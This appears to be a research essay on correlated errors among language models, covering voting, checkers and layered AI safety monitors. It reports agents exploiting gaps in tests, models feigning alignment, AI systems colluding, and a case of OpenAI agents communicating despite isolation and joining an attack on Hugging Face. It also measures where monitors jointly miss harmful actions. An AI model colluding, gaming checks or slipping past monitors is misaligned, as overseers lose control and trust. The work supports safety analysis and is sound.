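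Correcting for difficulty can hide shared mistakes, because researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models fail it. If every model had learned the same false belief, the question would count as hard, and the correction would remove the shared weakness the researchers were looking for. People's results on the same questions could help to distinguish hard questions from shared false beliefs. A developer who only wants a second model as a backup may not care about the cause, since both models fail either way.

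### Why models might share weaknesses

Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, especially from the public web, so models may absorb the same misconceptions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests this as a reason why errors were more correlated between DeepSeek and Llama (0.69) than between GPT-4o and either of them (0.53 and 0.58). Three models are too few to test this explanation.

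A developer may also train a model on another model's answers, which can pass on the other model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers partly to avoid this, but companies can also train on each other's outputs. That, or an undisclosed shared base model, could explain why a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra make similar mistakes.

The later stages of training may affect similarity between models more than the early ones. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, than among base models. They also compared a standard design, the transformer, with an alternative called Mamba. The table shows CAPA for three pairs of models of similar size.

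| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 transformer | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 transformer | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The similarity between the two transformers, which come from different developers, is four times as high for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data. They doubt that changing the architecture alone would make models diverse. Still, the Mamba model resembled Llama less than the Falcon transformer did, so architecture may have some effect, though one Mamba model isn't enough to settle the question.

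None of these comparisons shows what causes the similarity. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different data, or with different methods, and compare their errors.

Even without knowing the cause, a developer may be able to find models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compressed together than separately, after removing the effect of which characters they used. Pairs with more similar replies by this measure agreed more often on wrong answers. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the replies predicted this agreement much less well. The researchers haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

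### Beyond multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share, because with enough models one will often guess right. Chen asked the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Every model got 10 of the same questions wrong without the options, but there were essentially no such shared failures with them. Five language models graded the free-text answers, so shared mistakes among the graders could have affected the result. But Chen also found shared failures on tasks that a program could grade. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, and all 18 models tested on programming missed the same 5 of 63 problems.

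In forecasting, another open-ended task, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, since any sensible forecasters would err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

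The best evidence on agents comes from *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), which analysed seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each model attempted each task once in the same harness. Of the 994 failures, 45% were on the 64 tasks that no model solved. If the models had failed independently at their overall rates, we would expect fewer than one such task.

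Shi and Assunção then simulated models that differed only in general ability, on tasks that differed in difficulty but ranked the models in the same order. The simulation reproduced two features of the real results, within the range of chance:

- The best model solved 76.8% of tasks, while at least one of the seven solved 86.8%.
- When only one of two models solved a task, it was the weaker model 24.6% of the time.

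Results for 23 models also fitted the simulation, so difficulty and ability alone can explain the agents' overlap. However, the researchers warn that their test might miss some specialisation.

A smaller analysis used repeated runs by two older Llama models. Differences in task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and luck on individual runs accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to a particular task. Both models belong to the same family, so models from different companies may well differ more.

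Some of the 64 unsolved tasks may be broken, and the shared harness could have caused some of the joint failures. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where coding agents from several companies made the same mistake about circles, the choice of harness made only a modest difference. When two programs both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs 65% of the time if they came from the same harness and 55% of the time if they came from different ones.

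Agents that look things up can also share errors because they rely on the same information. In the study of prediction markets, three models had to use retrieved evidence to decide how each market had turned out. When they failed together, the evidence was typically ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

The clearest evidence that shared mistakes increase with capability, after correcting for difficulty, comes from copies of one model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had models interpret their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong at once 1.66 times as often as predicted from the difficulty of the case and the model's accuracy. Copies of the smaller Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini were not all wrong more often than predicted. On one kind of case, a mix of four Claude models made fewer joint errors than copies of Opus (7.5% vs. 9.0%), even though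 the models in the mix were less accurate.

The evidence about agents is thin. Shi and Assunção studied one benchmark and one harness, and Ron and colleagues studied a single program. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 or measured whether different agents take the same harmful actions, such as deleting a live database.

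## How much does running several agents help?

The gain from extra runs depends on how a developer combines the results. The developer can use voting, which takes the most common answer from repeated runs of one model or from several different models. An outside check, such as a set of tests or a human reviewer, can instead pick out an attempt that worked. Voting generally needs agents that are right more often than not, but a reliable check can get good results even from an agent that usually fails.

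### One model voting with itself

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least three of five succeed is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.7 this is about 84%. The last column below gives the chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds, which would be the success rate with a perfect check.

| Success rate of one attempt | Majority of five | At least one of five |
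|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.999% |

Voting makes an agent worse at tasks that it solves less than half the time, so it can raise one agent's score and lower another's even if both have the same average. Agent B from the first section, with a 70% chance on every task, would rise to 84%. Agent A, which always solves the same 70 tasks in 100, would stay at 70%. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time and each of the others 40% of the time also averages 70%, but voting would lower its score to 66%.

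The ShellBench results suggest that real agents may gain little. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. The published shares imply that at least two of its three attempts passed on about 64% of tasks, and at least one on 75%. A majority vote would therefore have added about one percentage point, and a perfect check, which picks a passing attempt whenever there is one, would have added about 13.

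Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice. In a vote over five answers, the right one then wins if it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time.

### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest success for voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The solver must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

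A fresh call to the model produced each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The software collected replies until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies are the same, the right one gains a lead of k votes first with probability

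1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Even if one reply in ten were wrong, a lead of eight votes would give it a 98% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

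The system made all the moves correctly. Several conditions helped:

- **A known procedure.** The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it.
- **Little to read.** Each move depends only on the position of the discs, so the model never saw a long history that could mislead it.
- **Answers that are easy to compare.** Two correct replies are identical, which makes votes simple to count.
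- **Mostly independent errors.** In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both.

Meyerson and colleagues had to take steps to make the errors more independent. They found that very long or badly formatted replies were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so their software discarded those replies. Without this filter, the first two replies were both wrong on many more moves than chance would predict. Even with it, one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong move than the right one in just one of the million positions, voting would probably have chosen the wrong move.

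Most long tasks lack these conditions. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug can't supply the steps, because finding them is most of the job. The right change may depend on thousands of lines of code, and two good solutions rarely match word for word. An agent that misreads the request may well misread it on every attempt.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the execution of a plan and left planning for later work. Their method looks better suited to routine jobs such as copying figures from thousands of invoices, where the procedure is known and each answer is short.

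### How many voters is a panel worth?

Different models have partly different weaknesses, but their errors are still correlated. Suppose n voters' errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas m independent voters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

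m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten voters with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent voters. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or two.

Two studies measured this for panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Its strongest panel was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

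| Panel | Voters | Error correlation | Effective voters | Average accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72% |
| Five small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 71% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93% |
| Six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 92% |

Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, but the panel of leading models reached only 93%. It still beat the mixed panel of eleven, which had more than twice as many effective voters. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of voters measures how much independent information a panel holds but doesn't predict how often its majority is right, which also depends on the accuracy of the individual voters.

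The panel of nine models scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the panel would have scored about 94% if the models had erred independently on items of the same difficulty. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would almost never be unanimously wrong.

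Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many items. Kohli judged an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, which may not match how hard it is for a model.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. If ten judges each assess 100 examples, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 examples. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference that disappeared when each example counted once.

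### Does agreement mean that an answer is right?

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. It sampled each model 25 times per question and tried five ways of combining the answers, including weighting them by the model's stated confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and none did better than chance on the questions about future events.

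They also gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models had correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so models may agree partly because they guess in similar ways.

Ning Liu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LLMs as a Jury*. The model Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Liu compared two ways of choosing among them: a majority vote of the 12, and the most common answer from a panel of four different models that had each solved the problem once.

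| Test | Majority of 12 runs | Panel of four models | At least one of the 12 right | All four models give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 37% | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 65% | 73% | 79% | 4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33% | 36% | 53% | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 44% | 46% | 49% | 14% |

On the AIME problems, the panel picked a correct solution whenever there was one. But there were only 30 problems. The panel's own answers were right on 70% of them, so some of the gain probably came from adding models that were better at maths than Qwen. Liu reports that different models still beat repeated runs of one model when their accuracy was matched.

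The two studies' results differ partly because of the kinds of questions they used. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken vote goes to it, whereas mistaken votes on a maths problem can scatter across many wrong answers. In this respect yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard them as the most favourable. They attribute the success of repeated sampling in maths to checkers that filter out wrong answers, but Liu's panel had no checker.

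Agreement between models is therefore decent evidence on a maths problem with a numerical answer, but much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question. The last column of the table gives the share of questions on which a unanimous panel of Liu's models would have given a user the wrong answer.

### Teams that divide the work

Agents can also split a task, with each relying on what the others report. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. They gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

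Teams did best at financial analysis, where a coordinating agent could assign company filings, news and operations to different agents. Their success rate rose from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. They did worst at a planning task based on the game Minecraft, in which each step depends on the last. Agents that worked without communicating succeeded at this task 17% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

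The study found that teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the text the agents produced, and they don't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. On average, teams of separate agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The software joined the separate agents' outputs together without taking a vote.

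An agent that receives another agent's mistake may well build on it, as models do with their own earlier errors. But once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. Coordination overhead explained more of the results. Teams used between 58% and 515% more text than a single agent at the same performance, which left less of a fixed budget for the task itself. A developer who paid for a larger budget might see better results.

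More capable agents gained less from working in teams. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On real software problems, where single agents averaged 52%, all four kinds of team did slightly worse. The 45% threshold may not hold for current agents, because the study's newest models date from 2025 and it used only 20 software problems per combination.

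### The best of four runs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four harnesses and gave each pairing four attempts at every task. The best of the four runs beat the average in all 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that they compared. The direction of this result is almost guaranteed, because the best of several scores can't be below their average and equals it only when all the scores are the same. The size of the gap is more informative:

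| Model and harness | Benchmark | Average of four runs | Best of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 in OpenCode | Software problems | 63% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex CLI | Customer services | 49% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6 in Codex CLI | Long-context planning | 36% | 71% |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI | Long-context planning | 87% | 93% |

These agents could often do tasks that they failed on a given attempt. But only the scores from each benchmark's official grader show which run was best. A user who received four answers from MiniMax M3 in OpenCode and chose one at random would still be right 63% of the time. To reach 82%, the user would have to recognise a correct answer whenever there was one.

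A good check can come close to this. Suppose a developer reruns an agent until a checker accepts the result. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Agent's success rate | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
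| 70% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

A weaker agent needs a more accurate checker. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of failures will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. With a perfect checker, a low success rate only makes the task take longer, since an agent that succeeds with probability p needs about 1/p attempts on average.

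Software tests usually have gaps, and an agent may find a way to pass them without doing the work. As agents get better at exploiting these gaps, the tests can accept a larger share of their wrong answers.

### A checker that does not err

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. In a formal proof, every step is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them.

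On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he had worked on it for months with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could have read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

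Claude's failed attempts don't affect whether the final proof is right, because Lean rejects any proof with even one invalid step. An agent that gets each line right 99.99% of the time would still make about 1,700 mistakes in 17 million lines, but it can keep repairing its work until no invalid steps remain.

A bug in Lean's kernel could still let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models helped people find several such bugs in 2026. He has not seen an AI agent exploit one unless someone asked it to, but Lean's developers now encourage people to run several separately written checkers on the same proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and the parts that the theorems depend on through a second kernel, and neither found an error.

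Using several checkers is a form of N-version programming, so they could in principle share a flaw. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, doesn't rely on their independence, because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof, along with another checker that has the same guarantee.

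A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they mean. This second check was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

Other results show why this step matters. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard adds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960,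 but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the whole paper, but a reader who saw that it passed Lean's checks could easily assume so.

Most requests to agents have no formal specification. A checker can confirm that a program passes its tests or that a booking exists in a database, but it has no exact standard for judging whether a report is clearer or a restaurant is a good choice.

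## What does this mean for safety measures built on redundancy?

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard to stop an AI agent from doing harm. A second model may review the agent's work. Software may check each proposed action against fixed rules, send it to another model to be judged, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model behave as intended. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind applies it to misuse.

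Like other forms of redundancy, defence in depth depends on safeguards catching problems that others miss. They may not do this when several of them are language models, because models often share mistakes and tend to overrate answers from models like themselves.

### Failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment. Two pumps of one design, maintained by one crew, can both stop for the same reason. Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated this risk with the beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a common cause. The model assumes that the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*. All other failures are independent. If each of n safeguards misses a problem with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is

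βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 5% of problems. If their failures are independent, 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of problems get past all three. If 10% of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that makes all three fail together (β = 0.1), 0.5% of problems get through for that reason alone, and the total is about 0.51%, some forty times higher.

| Safeguards, each missing 5% | All miss if independent | All miss if β = 0.1 | All miss if β = 0.5 |
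|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 2.56% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% | 2.50% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 2.50% |

Adding a fourth or fifth safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, because the chance that all of them miss a problem cannot fall below βp, where p is each safeguard's miss rate and β is the fraction of those misses shared by all of them. With three safeguards and a β of 0.1, halving either β or p would cut that chance roughly in half.

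The model is crude because it leaves out causes that defeat two safeguards but not the third. The related alpha-factor model includes them by giving each number of simultaneous failures its own probability. Nuclear engineers estimate the parameters of both models from pooled records of equipment failures. AI developers have no comparable records, so the β of 0.1 is only an illustration.

### Checks on an agent's actions

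*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, including 560 that a safeguard should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that each look for a pattern in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models).

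| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the overlap between the two judges corresponds to a β of about 0.46. One Claude judge alone missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. Adding a second Claude judge reduced the misses to 29, and adding a third reduced them to 26. Adding the rules to a single judge reduced them to 7, even though the rules were less accurate than either judge.

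Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The three safeguards with a β of 0.1 in the example above are worth about 1.8 independent ones. On Yang's stricter count, which treats an action referred to a human as missed, any two of the four judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers. The rules and a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

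A check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it would add to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges fail independently, because too few cases were missed by both to establish it. On 558 risky snippets of code collected by another team, where every check missed most cases, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection about cloud systems and software supply chains, areas they were not written for. A check that misses half of everything can at best halve what another check lets through, however different their errors are.

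It is also unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Yang estimated that differences in how hard the actions were to judge explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted referrals. The rest may come from weaknesses the judges share, or from difficulty the analysis failed to capture.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

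Dung and Mai reasoned about when alignment techniques might fail, because nobody can test the techniques on 560 examples of the failure that matters most, a highly capable system causing a catastrophe. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, then used the research literature and their own judgement to decide whether each condition gives each technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

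The conditions are:

- Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
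- Good behaviour learned in training fails to carry over safely to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
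| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust activity inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

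Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current training methods, but they are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two. By this analysis, a developer who adds either of those to human feedback gains no protection against any of the five.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, while representation engineering does not depend on people being able to judge the work. The only condition that could make both fail is unsafe behaviour in new situations, which also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances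 as the rest.

Whether ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are safer than one that fails 1% of the time depends on how often the ten fail together. If their failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time and are worse than the single technique. In the beta-factor model, β is the share of each technique's failures that come from a cause common to all ten. With a β of 0.1, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique.

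Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it has several weaknesses. Their ratings are mostly yes or no, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. Two techniques threatened by the same condition may not both fail when it arises, and techniques with no listed condition in common might still share an unlisted one. The ratings are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai's table rates iterated amplification as having no problem with deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise the number of conditions that threaten it from two to four.

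The overlap among the three feedback techniques seems the most secure finding, because all three share a training process and depend on someone or something evaluating the model's output. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is more speculative. Dung and Mai know of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate, and they leave open whether debate would work with the usual training process.

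### Is imperfect redundancy still worth having?

Redundant checks can prevent a lot of harm even when their errors are far from independent. Yang's second Claude judge halved the number of harmful actions that got through, even though its errors overlapped heavily with the first judge's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI too unreliable to work alone can still be useful as a check on people. People lose attention over long periods, miss things they are not looking for, and get used to breaking rules. If a technician overlooks 10% of laboratory hazards and an AI overlooks 30%, together they would overlook only 3%, provided their errors are unrelated and the technician does not become less careful.

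Better models should also make better monitors. The joint miss rate cannot fall below βp, so monitors that miss half as many problems would halve that floor if β stayed the same, but leave it unchanged if β doubled. Much of the disagreement about layered AI safeguards is over whether p falls faster than β rises. On multiple-choice tests, the errors of more accurate models overlap more relative to chance, but the models can still share fewer errors in total. Yang's results cannot show whether the same is true of monitors, because they do not track β across generations of models.

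A newer model is not always a stricter monitor, either. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the harmful actions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4%. The older model also flagged 20% of the harmless actions, compared with 1% for the newer one, so the two may differ more in caution than in ability. Some of the difference may also come from how Yang ran the tests, since in earlier results Sonnet 4.6 missed 7% of harmful actions and flagged only 2% of harmless ones.

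The main worry about using AI to check AI is that a single weakness could affect every stage of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this risk in software that AI systems write, defend and test. If the same kind of model does all three jobs, it may introduce a flaw, miss it in review and fail to test for it. As agents take over more of the reviewing and testing, there are fewer people who might notice the flaw.

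Copies of one model are especially poor safeguards against each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face instead of acting as a check on the others.

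### Safety cases that multiply

These questions matter most when a developer has to argue that a system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have relied on safety cases for decades. AI developers have begun to write their own, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises them for misunderstanding parts of the older practice.

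If three safeguards each miss 5% of problems in separate tests, those results do not justify multiplying the rates to claim in a safety case that all three miss the same problem only 0.0125% of the time. As with N-version programs, the developer would have to test the safeguards together. Supporting the 0.0125% figure with 95% confidence takes about 24,000 test problems, none of them missed by all three safeguards. Supporting the 5% figure for a single safeguard takes about 60 with no misses.

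Even a small doubt about independence can dominate the result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how doubts about parts of a safety case carry through to its main claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the three safeguards are independent but sees a 10% chance that they always fail together. The assessor should then expect a joint miss rate of

0.9 × 0.0125% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%.

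Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt. Finding out whether the doubt is justified would do much more for the safety case than making each safeguard slightly more accurate.

### Making safeguards fail differently

Using models from different developers is one of the easiest ways to add diversity, but it achieved little in Yang's test. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models overlapped with one another. A developer that does this also has to send its data to another company or run a second model itself, and may have to accept a weaker model.

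*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that using different models also offers little protection if they all read the same corrupted search index or use the same faulty tool. If a database wrongly lists a payment as approved, three models that consult it may all agree to send the money. At least one check would need a separate source, which someone has to build and keep up to date.

Yang's results suggest that adding a check that uses a different kind of method helps more than adding a model from a different company. Fixed rules need little computation and are easy to inspect, but people have to write them for each new area of work. Restricting an agent's permissions protects more because it works even when no monitor recognises the danger, but it also blocks deletions that the user wants. Exact checkers such as Lean are stronger still, but they work only for the few tasks that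 have a formal specification.

People probably differ from language models more than the models differ from one another, but human review is slow and expensive. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a company can usually afford to have people review only a small share. If an AI chooses which actions a person sees, the person cannot catch problems in the actions it doesn't pass on.

More diverse checks can also cause more false alarms. Suppose any one of three checks can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions. Together they will block about 14% of harmless actions if their false alarms are independent, but only 5% if their false alarms coincide. Users who get too many false alarms may switch a check off.

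Aircraft makers have long made redundant computers deliberately different from one another. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes the two types of flight-control computer on Airbus's electronically controlled aircraft. On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors and software, and engineers generate their code with different tools. The secondary computers also leave out features such as the autopilot, which makes them simpler and more robust.

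The precaution has proved useful in flight. On one A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type, because a batch of them contained a part that could not withstand the temperatures required by its specification. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers. Traverse and colleagues credit the second type of computer with helping keep the controls available in both cases.

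Airbus at first let the two design teams choose their components separately. As the number of electronics suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick the same parts, so Airbus had them agree to use different ones. AI developers are in a similar position because there are few leading model makers, and they train on much the same public text. Developers will probably have to choose differences on purpose, as researchers did when they varied programmers' methods, and then test whether those differences matter.

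### What a developer would have to publish

A developer who claims that redundancy makes a system safer should run every safeguard on the same cases and publish how many got past all of them. The cases should resemble the system's real work, including areas the safeguards' designers did not prepare for. In Yang's test, the rules and all four judges together missed 2 of the 560 harmful actions, or 0.36% (95% confidence interval: about 0.04% to 1.3%). Multiplying the five separate miss rates, with referrals to a human counted as misses, would have predicted about 0.004%, which is roughly a hundredth of the observed rate and well below the interval.

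Without results from testing the safeguards together, the most cautious claim is that the whole system misses no more problems than its best single safeguard. This holds even if all the safeguards miss the same problems, provided that any one of them can stop an action and that they perform in use as they did in testing. Each additional safeguard would then be judged by the problems it catches that the others miss, rather than by its score when tested alone.

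Whoever publishes the figures should also define what counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The 1.4% figure is fair only if someone reviews the referrals and decides correctly. Yang found that switching between the two counting methods reversed five of the study's conclusions.

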